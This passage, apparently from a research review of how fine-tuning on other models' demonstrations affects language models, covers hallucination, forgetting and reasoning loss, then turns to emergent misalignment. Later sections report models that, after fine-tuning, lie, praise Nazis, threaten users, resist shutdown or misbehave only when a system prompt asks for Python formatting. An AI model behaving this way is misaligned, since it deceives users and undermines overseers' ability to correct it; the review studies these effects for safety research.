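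Goldberg points out that, in practice, developers don't know which facts a model knows. Sampling the model's answers, as both groups did, gives a reasonable estimate for short factual questions. Estimating its knowledge is harder for a biography that mixes familiar and unfamiliar details.

For long answers, Kang and colleagues used RL with a reward model, a second model that scores responses. A reward model can also learn a bad habit from external text, because it may see high scores attached to true statements it cannot verify and start scoring unfamiliar claims highly. The group compared a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text with one trained on samples from Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from. Automatic fact-checking gave these shares of true statements:

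| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference texts | 47% | 45% |
| RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text | 53% | 54% |
| RL, reward model trained on Llama's own text | 64% | 80% |

### New facts that displace old ones

A habit of guessing doesn't obviously explain why a model would lose the answers it knew best. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) treat this loss as forgetting, and count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning.

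In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts. During the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained no unknown facts, accuracy stayed high.

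The group then tried two ways to prevent the loss. In the first, they updated only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and appear to store many facts. In the second, a form of self-distillation, they trained the model on known facts for one epoch, saved a copy, and then added a penalty to the SFT loss for moving the model's output probabilities away from the copy's.

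| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on known test facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | None in the data | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts, all parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All parameters, with self-distillation | Over 93% | 91% |

Training only the attention layers protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. Self-distillation let the model learn new facts and keep old ones, with a drop of only about 2 points from the peak. The model still trained on the external answers, so the damage was avoidable even though the answers came from outside the model and were new to it. Penalising changes to the parameters worked much less well than penalising changes to the output probabilities.

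The effect was smaller on ordinary training data. The group fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. Accuracy on known facts was 82.0% before training, 79.5% after SFT, and 85.2% after SFT with self-distillation. Self-distillation also did slightly better in an automatic comparison of response quality.

To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. The places had either realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), or random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the facts in both cases. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when it learned a million realistic names, but by no more than 4 points when it learned random identifiers, whether there were a thousand or a million.

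Two intermediate kinds of name, made by replacing parts of the realistic names with pieces of identifiers, gave intermediate results. With 10,000 facts of each kind, forgetting rose with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented places and of real cities, measured before fine-tuning:

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
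| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The explanation they offer is interference, in which learning about one place changes the answers for places with similar representations. In their simplified mathematical model, a single training step on a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old place by

$$\delta_y = \eta \cdot g_y \cdot \rho$$

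where η is the learning rate, g_y is how strongly the step favours that answer, and ρ is the similarity between the new place and the old one. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, and Milan's stored answer is lost if "Greece" overtakes "Italy". A random identifier produces the same update, but little of it reaches Milan.

The mathematical model explains the trend better than the amounts. It predicts that the total disturbance from M new facts grows roughly as ρ√M. With the measured similarities as ρ, a million random identifiers give 0.45 × 1,000 = 450, and 10,000 realistic names give 0.71 × 100 = 71. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they did less. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative, and the raw similarity figures may overstate the overlap that matters.

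### Early collapse in small models

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, also attribute the loss to interference between stored facts. They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, then fine-tuned them on biographies of new people. Knowledge of the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. In the experiments of Gekhman and Kaplan, the models lost old facts later, mostly as they learned the new ones.

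The difference may arise because a pretrained model has to learn how to answer questions during fine-tuning, and the gains from this could hide an early loss of facts. The biography models had already learned the format, and their only facts came from the biographies.

Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns remained stable during the collapse. They also reproduced its main features in a tiny network without attention, which suggests that the damage occurs in the feed-forward layers. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial drop.

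The same models also made confident, wrong predictions about people they had never seen. They began doing this during pretraining, as soon as they learned facts about individuals, so they had not learned it from a demonstrator who knew more than they did. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) also traces some guessing to pretraining, and adds that most benchmarks encourage it by penalising expressions of uncertainty. Mismatched demonstrations can therefore strengthen a tendency the model already has.

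### Small models trained on larger models' answers

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested Schulman's prediction about small models. They had LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B answer trivia questions and made a training set from each model's results, keeping its correct answers and replacing its wrong ones with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on each set and tested it on 17,524 other questions. The table averages the counts they reported after each of five epochs.

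| Source of the training labels | Wrong | Correct | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, the model itself | 704 | 7,043 | 9,777 |
| LLaMA 13B, the larger model | 1,491 | 7,830 | 8,202 |

The model trained on the larger model's labels attempted about 1,570 more questions and got half of them right. Its wrong answers increased by 787, about doubling, as Schulman's argument predicts, but its correct answers also increased by 787. The share of its answers that were wrong rose from 9% to 16%. Whether that made the model less useful depends on how harmful a mistake is.

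The evidence for the prediction is fairly weak. Wee and Baghdadi tested one pair of models, the larger less than twice the size of the smaller. The 13B model's training set probably also contained fewer "I don't know" answers, which may have trained the small model to answer more questions in general. A better comparison would keep the number of those answers the same. Kang and colleagues did this with randomly placed labels and found that abstention worked properly only when the labels matched the model's own knowledge. They did not try labels from a larger model.

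Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on text from either a pretrained model or a version of it that could look up documents. Training on the second kind of text made the model less factual, even though the added information came from reference documents. Gekhman and colleagues, who cite this work, suggest that the text contained facts new to the model.

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 models on several instruction datasets, including Alpaca. When a fine-tuned model stated something false, the wrong words often came from training examples on similar subjects. Models also invented details when they imitated long, thorough answers, but less so after training on simplified versions of the same answers. LoRA, a method that updates only a small set of added parameters, gave more factual responses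 than updating the whole model. The study does not compare external answers with the model's own, so it can't show how much of the harm came from another model's knowledge.

### Guessing and interference

A learned habit of guessing mostly explains a model's errors on questions it could never answer, where it might otherwise have said "I don't know", while interference with stored facts mostly explains why it loses answers it once had. Kang and colleagues' results strongly favour habit as the explanation for the first kind of error, because changing only the training labels changed the model's guesses in the predicted direction.

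For known questions, the evidence supports interference better than a general habit. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, a model trained only on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of highly known questions correctly at the early stopping point, so seeing thousands of answers it didn't know had not made it ignore what it did know. The large drops in accuracy came later, when it learned the new facts. The contrast between realistic names and random identifiers also fits interference much better, since both sets of examples trained the model to give answers it didn't know.

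Kaplan and colleagues' experiments do not rule out the habit of guessing. They measured only questions the model had answered correctly before, so they could not detect new guesses on questions it could not answer before. The random identifiers are also easy to recognise, so a model could learn to guess the country of anything labelled "Loc_" without learning to guess about ordinary towns.

Some results fit both explanations. Gekhman and colleagues found that learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of question absent from the training data, though by less than half as much. They attribute this to a learned habit of giving answers without a basis in knowledge, but interference between loosely related facts could have the same effect. Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know" doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because it stops the model from practising guesses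 and also removes the new facts that could interfere with old ones.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) complicate the idea that new facts overwrite old ones. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. When they fine-tuned it on unknown facts of one type, such as universities, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. The model also paid less attention to the person's name when answering. A few unknown facts did much more harm if the training data contained no known facts of the same type.

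The damage was largely reversible. The group trained a model on unknown facts first, then on a set of known facts that made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy on other known facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples throughout training worked less well. The late examples helped even with types of fact they didn't include, so the model was not simply relearning those facts. Much of the knowledge must have survived, though the model had temporarily stopped using it.

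This conflicts with Zucchet and colleagues' finding that attention stayed stable while stored facts deteriorated. The two groups used very different models, and their measures of attention may not be comparable. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that interference may disrupt recall of a fact without erasing it, which would fit the recovery Dang and colleagues observed.

The two problems need different remedies. Stopping training early, self-distillation, and training on known facts late in the process can protect what the model already knows, but none of them gives it examples of admitting ignorance. "I don't know" labels do, if the developer bases them on what this particular model knows. Labels made for a larger model will miss some of the facts that a smaller model doesn't know.

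## Examples written in another model's reasoning style

Training on demonstrations can make a model worse at solving problems even when they contain only facts it already knows. The pirate experiment described earlier comes from a study of this kind of damage, posted on LessWrong in May 2026. The researchers also trained models on other models' answers to everyday chat requests, and some of the trained models became much worse at mathematics.

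The requests came from Alpaca, and the training used LoRA. The students included Qwen models of several sizes, Llama-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The teachers ranged from Llama-8B, a weak model, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers then gave each student 200 problems from each of four tests.

Scores on MMLU and the instruction-following test IFEval mostly held steady. Scores on MATH-500 and a harder set of olympiad problems often fell, and the size of the drop varied greatly with the pairing of teacher and student. Within MATH-500, scores fell most on the hardest problems. Alpaca contains some simple mathematics, but removing it made no difference.

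As in the forgetting experiments, the damage mainly affected long written reasoning, with little effect on one-token answers such as those on MMLU. The milder results are weaker evidence because the tests were small. On a 200-problem test, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a difference of a few points between two students could easily be due to chance.

### A weak teacher, surprising text or random noise

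Qwen models got worse even after training on answers by stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so copying a teacher's weaknesses probably doesn't explain all of the damage. It is the simplest explanation, because even a chat answer may reveal how capable its author is, and a student could lower its loss by imitating that level of ability. But a line fitted to the damage and the gap in ability predicted substantial damage even from a teacher exactly as good as the student, and apparently reached zero damage only for a teacher about 13 points better.

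The Llama models account for much of the correlation between the ability gap and the damage, which fell to 0.389 without them. They are poor at mathematics, and their answers tend to harm other models. A weak teacher may increase the damage, but the Llama models could also be harmful for another reason, such as their style.

The researchers next considered whether high perplexity could be the cause. SFT makes the largest updates on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so training on very high-perplexity text might disrupt the parameters. The weak correlation reported earlier is evidence against this, as is the mild effect of training on Llama-8B's lists of three-digit numbers, which had higher perplexity for the students than its chat answers did.

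The number lists show that surprising text can be harmless, but they don't rule out harm from text that is surprising because the teacher writes differently from the student. By the earlier formula for forward KL, the student's average loss on a teacher's text is the teacher's own unpredictability plus the student's divergence from the teacher, and only the divergence reflects a mismatch. If both models pick uniformly among the 900 three-digit numbers and each number is one token, the perplexity is 900, but the divergence is zero and the gradient updates to the student cancel out on average.

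One experiment suggests that SFT did not simply disturb the parameters more or less at random, which would have made the model worse at everything. The researchers labelled half the training examples "mode A" in the system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) and paired them with the student's own answers. They labelled the other half "mode B" and paired them with the teacher's answers. The trained student did as well as before in mode A and worse in mode B, so the same parameters supported both good and bad reasoning, depending on the label.

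That is good evidence against random damage, although the student's own answers may have protected its performance in mode A. The result also held for the Qwen students when the researchers updated all the parameters instead of using LoRA. Llama-70B got worse in both modes, perhaps because its answers are hard to tell apart from Llama-8B's.

### The case for an unfamiliar reasoning style

The researchers favor the explanation that the student adopts a reasoning style it is bad at using. They define reasoning style as a model's habitual phrases, order of steps, ways of splitting up a problem, checks and notation. They point out that RL has trained these models to reason only in their own style.

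Their best evidence is that most students that had trained on Llama-8B's answers soon regained their original scores after brief training on chat answers they had written before the damage. Everyday chat answers cannot teach olympiad mathematics, so much of the students' ability must have survived.

The damaged Qwen models also did better when the researchers started their solutions with a few words in their old style, taken from the undamaged model. Such an opening might help any model by solving part of the problem, so the researchers also gave Qwen openings to Llama models. The damaged Qwen models improved much faster than the Llama models did.

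Two further experiments changed what the student had to imitate. The number lists contain no reasoning for a student to copy, which would explain why they did little harm. The other experiment used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which can answer directly or after reasoning in writing. The researchers trained these models on the teacher's answers with written reasoning switched off, then switched it on for the tests. This did less damage than the usual training, as one would expect if the harm comes from changing the reasoning itself.

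Finally, they tried inoculation prompting, which means asking for a behaviour during training so that the model does not show it without the request. During training, the prompt included ten Alpaca requests with Llama-8B's answers. These examples make Llama-8B's style more probable, so the parameters should need to change less to produce it. When the examples were removed for testing, Qwen-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed less damage than usual. Llama-70B and Qwen-4B benefited less. Ten examples answered by Qwen-30B never helped, so the examples had to be in the teacher's own style.

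The researchers say they "tentatively believe" the explanation and describe each piece of evidence as weak on its own. That seems right. Recovery shows that the damage is easy to reverse, but this could also be true under other explanations. Inoculation is a more specific test of style, but it worked well for only some students.

The explanation would also help reconcile this study with the experiments in which models learned from long mathematical solutions. Zhang and colleagues saw an early dip followed by recovery, as did Ren and colleagues. Their demonstrations contained difficult reasoning, so the students could practise reasoning in the new style. A student trained on Alpaca mostly learns the teacher's style and gets little practice using it on hard problems.

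### Pirate talk and answers written with a hint

Demonstrations written by another model are usually also off-policy for the student. The pirate experiment separates the effect of being off-policy from the effect of outside authorship, because the models wrote the off-policy answers themselves. Training on those answers did little harm.

In this study, the harm came from using examples written by another model, not from off-policy data as such. Training a model on text it would not have written does not always harm it. For example, a pirate accent can change nearly every sentence without changing how the model works through a problem.

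Training a model on its own text can still harm it if the prompt used to generate that text changes how the model reasons. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave 100 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Unaided, the model wrote an average of 13,054 tokens and used words such as "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps" 182.5 times. With a full solution in the prompt, it wrote 1,873 tokens and used such words 8.8 times.

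The group then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of each kind, without the solutions in the prompt.

| Training | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Own answers, written unaided | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Own answers, written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

The student model had written all the training answers itself, and all were correct, but training on those it wrote with a hint cut its AIME24 score by more than half. Kim and colleagues argue that a model given the solution has no need to express doubt or look for mistakes. A student trained on such answers learns to write with the same confidence on problems where it isn't given the solution.

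The answers written with a hint were also about one-sixth as long, so the comparison doesn't show whether the harm came from losing words that express doubt or from losing reasoning in general. It does show that who wrote the examples doesn't always predict whether training on them will do harm.

A reasoning style can be worth protecting even if the model didn't learn it through RL. This model learned its style by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and still came to depend on it.

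### Teachers from the same family

If style is what matters, a teacher that writes like the student should do little harm even when it is a different model. In the rewriting experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy, the student Qwen3.5-4B scored about 73% to 74% on GPQA-Diamond before training. After training on its own rewrites of two sets of answers, it scored 67% and 69%. Training on rewrites by a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model gave almost exactly the same scores, while training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 reduced the score to between 57% and 60%.

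The damage increased with the average negative log-probability of the rewrites under the student. This probably doesn't contradict the LessWrong study's result on perplexity, because all these rewrites were prose versions of the same starting answers. Differences in their perplexity are therefore more likely to reflect distance from the student than the unpredictability that dominates the perplexity of a list of numbers. De la Fuente and Conmy caution that they did not vary distance independently of which teacher they used.

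Their results on mathematics fit the style explanation less well. On 400 MATH problems, training on another model's rewrites did no more harm than training on the student's own. The LessWrong study, however, found most of its damage in mathematics. The two studies used different models and training answers, so it remains unclear which kinds of reasoning a foreign style can harm.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, varied the style more directly. They wanted to improve Qwen3-8B's programming by training it on solutions from GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. In one version of the data, GPT-OSS wrote the substance of the reasoning, while Qwen wrote the final answer and connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see". The table compares this version with other ways of dividing the work. LiveCodeBench v5 and OJBench are programming tests.

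| Author of the reasoning | Author of the final answer | LiveCodeBench v5 | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 55.1 | 18.8 |
| GPT-OSS | GPT-OSS | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-OSS | Qwen | 47.9 | 12.5 |
| Qwen | GPT-OSS | 35.3 | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS, with Qwen's connecting phrases | Qwen | 62.9 | 25.4 |

Qwen wrote the final answers in both the third and last rows, so the rows differ mainly in the source of the connecting phrases. That change turned a 7.2-point loss on LiveCodeBench into a 7.8-point gain. All the runs trained for up to nine epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a setting at which other researchers have seen severe forgetting. The learning rate may have worsened the losses, but it cannot explain the difference between the datasets.

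The mixed data may have helped partly because its solutions were better, as well as more familiar. With a limit of 40,000 tokens per solution, the jointly written solutions solved about 11 percentage points more of OJBench than GPT-OSS's own, apparently because Qwen's phrases led GPT-OSS to finish sooner.

The fourth row of the table also conflicts with the idea that final answers written by another model are safe. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen lost more when it wrote the reasoning and GPT-OSS wrote the answer than when GPT-OSS wrote everything. The LessWrong study used chat answers with reasoning switched off. In programming, the final answer contains the code that the test grades, and a second model's answer may not follow from the reasoning before it.

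Using Qwen's phrases helped most when the teacher was least like Qwen. The advantage over training on the teacher's text alone was 1.1 points with a much larger Qwen teacher, 3.5 with DeepSeek-R1 and 16.8 with GPT-OSS. But Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger student, improved slightly on two programming tests even when trained on GPT-OSS's unaltered solutions.

The effect also depended on the student's earlier training. The same GPT-OSS solutions that harmed Qwen3-8B improved Qwen3-8B-Base, the version without later training, though the base model still performed well below the ordinary Qwen3-8B. This fits the earlier point that a base model has less of a working style to lose.

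### One teacher and two students

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fine-tuned two student models on the same 40,000 correct mathematical solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-14B-Base improved sharply on mathematics competitions such as AIME but got worse on ten of 14 tests outside mathematics. Gemma-3-12B-IT, from Google, got worse on all 14 and gained much less in mathematics.

The Qwen student improved on the other four. The table shows scores on six of the tests, including one in mathematics, before and after training.

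| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 → 63.0 | 25.9 → 31.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 56.1 | 38.1 → 32.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 61.8 | 69.3 → 49.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 → 18.8 | 30.5 → 8.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 22.0 | 69.3 → 23.9 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 → 0.0 | 61.2 → 0.0 |

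To support its view that the teacher suited the Qwen student better, the paper analyses SFT with a simplified model of reasoning. In this model, a student first chooses a strategy, such as algebra or exhaustive search, and then carries it out. Training on one problem affects the choice on another according to their overlap, c, a measure of how similarly the student represents the two problems. The support for strategy z on a new problem x′ is the sum of the overlaps with the training problems on which the teacher used z:

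$$\text{support}(z) = \sum_{i \,:\, \text{teacher used } z \text{ on } x_i} c(x', x_i)$$

Under the theorem, if SFT continues to its limit, the student can choose only the strategy with the most support on the new problem, or any of those tied for the most support. If none of these strategies can solve the problem, the student's chance of choosing a workable one falls to zero.

Suppose a new problem has an overlap of 0.5 with one training problem and 0.3 with each of two others. Algebra solves all three, but the teacher used algebra only on the first and search on the other two. Algebra has a support of 0.5 and search has 0.6, so only search survives. If the new problem is too large to search, the student can no longer solve it. Under RL, every training problem that a strategy can solve counts toward its support, whether or not a teacher demonstrated it. Algebra would then have a support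 of 1.1, compared with 0.6 for search, and would survive.

The theorem explains how identical demonstrations can affect two students differently, because the students may represent the problems differently. It does not predict that a student from the teacher's family will do better. The student's initial preferences affect how it divides probability among the surviving strategies but not which strategies survive. The proof assumes that the training problems do not overlap and that training runs to its limit, but the real runs lasted one and a half epochs.

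The comparison has the confound noted earlier, because only the Gemma student had already been through instruction training. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, that kind of difference determined whether the same solutions helped or harmed two versions of one Qwen model. A fairer test of compatibility would use the base versions of both students.

### Suppressed and erased ability

A model can score low after fine-tuning because it lost an ability or only because it stopped using it. The HaluEval scores of zero suggest that the students stopped using it. The test asks for a yes or no, so even guessing would get some answers right. A score of zero therefore suggests that the students no longer gave answers the grader could read.

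The same problem appeared when de la Fuente and Conmy trained all the parameters of Qwen3-32B on reasoning by Claude Opus. The model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from about 70% to 50.5%, and the share of questions on which it gave a readable final answer fell from 98% to 71%. A higher token limit would not have helped much, since when the model answered, it usually did so well before the limit. It was less accurate than the original even on the questions it finished, so unfinished answers explain only part of the loss.

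They also tested whether ordinary examples had to be the model's own to protect it. GPQA accuracy was 71.7% when the training data included 2,956 general instructions answered by Qwen, and 38.9% when Claude Sonnet answered the same instructions. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is large and supports the LessWrong study's argument that a student recovers by returning to its own way of reasoning.

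The LessWrong researchers also let a damaged Qwen-30B make up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem. It trailed the original model by less as the number of attempts grew, which suggests that it could still solve many problems but did so less often. The gap never closed completely, and some narrowing is expected as both models approach the maximum score. RL on olympiad problems restored performance in some student models, but not reliably.

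*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, an analysis of model internals, similarly found that SFT for reasoning repurposes features the base model already had and suppresses others that only the base model used.

Full-parameter training gave less consistent results in the LessWrong study. The Qwen students recovered completely after training on their own earlier answers, but Llama-70B did not. Llama-70B may have lost some of its ability, or it may have needed different examples to recover it.

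Restoring a model's accuracy can also undo what the demonstrations were meant to teach. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on the Claude examples and then on its own answers, its GPQA accuracy returned to 71.2%, but it largely lost the behaviour the examples had instilled.

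## Changes in character, values and unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on subjects that the examples never mention. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers with code containing security flaws that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not disclose. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The group called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means harmful or dishonest in ways the developer did not want.

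The effect depended on what the answers implied about the assistant. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments from the original work. In one, the answers to the same requests contained secure code. In the other, the code was insecure, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. In both cases, the model showed almost no misalignment on the standard test questions. The models being trained wrote none of these answers, so training on answers from an outside source does not by itself make a model malicious.

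Harmless examples can still make a model's character less stable. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) had GPT-4o answer a personality questionnaire as 100 different characters, repeating each item ten times per character. Robustness, a measure of how consistently the model answers as the same character, fell by 77% after training on insecure code and by 57% after training on secure code. Only training on insecure code greatly increased the share of answers with the most extreme ratings, from 30% to 60%.

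Training on bad examples from subjects other than programming can have the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. On 168 prompts about other subjects, these models gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, respectively.

### Persona vectors and the projection difference

A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to find the pattern of activations behind a character trait. An automated pipeline takes a description of the trait, such as "evil", and writes prompts that bring out either the trait or its opposite. The persona vector v is the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases:

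$$v = \text{average}(a \mid \text{trait shown}) - \text{average}(a \mid \text{trait not shown})$$

Adding this vector to the model's activations while it writes changes the model's character. With the "evil" vector the model talks about unethical acts, with the "sycophancy" vector it flatters the user, and with the "hallucination" vector it makes things up. The vectors therefore help cause these behaviours.

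The same vectors can help predict what a dataset will do to a model before anyone trains on it. The projection difference compares each training response with the model's own response to the same prompt. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write it as

$$\text{projection difference} = v \cdot \big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big]$$

where x is the prompt, y is the training response, y′ is the model's own response and a is the model's activation for each. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

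Suppose activations had only two numbers and the "evil" vector were (0.6, 0.8). A training response with activations (3, 2) would score 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. If the model's own response had activations (2, 1), it would score 2.0, and the projection difference would be 1.4. Training on the first response should push the model towards the trait.

Responses sampled from the model itself have a projection difference of zero on average, so the measure is a distance from the model's natural behaviour along a single trait. Unlike perplexity, which reflects everything surprising about a text, including its vocabulary and formatting, the projection difference reflects only what bears on the trait. A dataset could therefore be very different from what the model would write and still have a projection difference near zero.

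Anthropic's researchers tested the measure on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using datasets designed to make models evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. Datasets with a higher average projection difference generally produced more of the trait. One dataset contained only maths problems with wrong answers, yet a model trained on it became more evil and sycophantic, and hallucinated more.

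The researchers also applied the measure to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with language models. Training on samples with a high projection difference produced more of the trait than training on random samples, and training on samples with a low one typically produced less. This held even after another model had removed the samples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining samples looked harmless, but requests for romantic roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination.

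Kowal and colleagues tested the projection difference independently. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on datasets that were half harmless and half harmful, ranked the examples by several methods, removed the highest-ranked ones and trained again. The projection difference did well with bad medical advice and misaligned opinions, but it was less reliable with mathematical mistakes. A warning would be most useful in cases like this, because few people would expect wrong sums to make a model evil.

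Their derivation suggests that this is because the projection difference only approximates a fuller calculation of how each example changes the trait. It leaves out how a parameter update made for one prompt affects other prompts, which should matter more when the training examples are unlike the test questions. The approximation is much faster, taking 142 seconds for 1,000 examples compared with 1,170 for their own method.

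In a more ordinary case, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people. The model's score on a conversation test rose from 38 to 67, while its "evil" score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. They also trained the model on only the safest 5% of the data, selected by a simpler filter that scored each training response without subtracting the score of the model's own response. This gave the same conversation score and an evil score of 0.8. Imitating people had a real but very small effect on character here, and a developer could avoid most of it without using the model's own answers.

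### Why wrong sums might produce a worse character

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that training a model to get sums wrong shifts it along an existing persona direction, because this is more efficient than learning the wrong sums without changing in any other way. Fine-tuning can, in effect, add the same vector to the model's activations on every prompt. One such shift makes all the bad answers more probable, and it also affects the model's responses to prompts about other subjects.

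The directions appear to exist beforehand. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors from early stages of pretraining and found that these vectors could still steer the finished chat model. This fits the account by Marks and colleagues, in which later training selects among characters learned in pretraining.

An experiment by Anthropic supports the idea more directly. The researchers added the unwanted persona vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. If training would otherwise have produced that shift, adding the vector should reduce how much training changes the parameters. The models did acquire less of the trait, with little or no loss on MMLU. The method, called preventative steering, requires the developer to know which trait to guard against.

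### Ordinary-looking data with side effects

Insecure code and wrong sums are visibly bad, but training data that looks normal can also change unrelated behaviour. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that found 6,575 such datasets, each with about 150 examples, across eight behaviours that included threatening the user, resisting shutdown and speaking as if from the nineteenth century. One dataset consisted of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

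People found these effects hard to predict. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read some of the datasets and tried to choose a behaviour that each would produce. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, which was that high because many datasets produced several behaviours. The best language model was right 86% of the time, though much of its success came from guessing "resisting shutdown", which was very common.

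The search used a single small model, Qwen3-1.7B, but 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other Qwen and Llama models tested. So the content of the datasets seems to matter more than how it differs from one model's usual behaviour. For the most surprising datasets, the figure was 53%.

The number 6,575 doesn't measure how often such accidents happen, because the researchers built the datasets to cause them. Many of the effects were also weak, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. But at least one such accident has happened in a commercial product. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and that made the model more dishonest.

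### Lies from the model itself and from another model

Dubiński and colleagues compared training a model on its own lies with training it on another model's, to separate the effect of what bad examples say from the effect of who wrote them. They instructed GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and to be truthful about everything else. They then fine-tuned each model twice, once on its own answers and once on the other model's. Because they kept the instruction in the prompt during fine-tuning, a model's own answers were close to on-policy. They discarded answers that contained a word beginning with "a", since training on completely unfiltered samples would have changed very little.

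When the researchers repeated the instruction and asked unrelated questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own lies and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. When they reworded the instruction, the model trained on its own lies showed no misalignment, but the one trained on Qwen's lies still did. In further tests, on-policy data helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably but did not help Qwen3-32B.

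The group also built five datasets that ranged from familiar to unfamiliar for the model being trained. Misalignment rose with the text's average negative log-probability, so unfamiliar text seems to make the problem worse, although GPT-4.1 could also become misaligned when trained on lies it had written itself.

A small student project at Harvard provides weak evidence in the same direction. The student trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,000 ordinary requests, paired with either the original answers from larger models or new answers written by the Llama model itself. Training on its own answers slightly improved both alignment and coherence, as judged by GPT-4o. Training on the larger models' answers left alignment about the same but made the writing less coherent, and the model sometimes answered a question and then began a second answer. The experiment used one very small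 model and a single automatic judge, and the improvement in alignment came mainly from following the question more closely.

Standard tests may miss a change in character. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. The model then gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code. The harmless data had taught the model to behave well only in some contexts, and the formatting request brought back the misaligned behaviour.

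### Damaged model organisms

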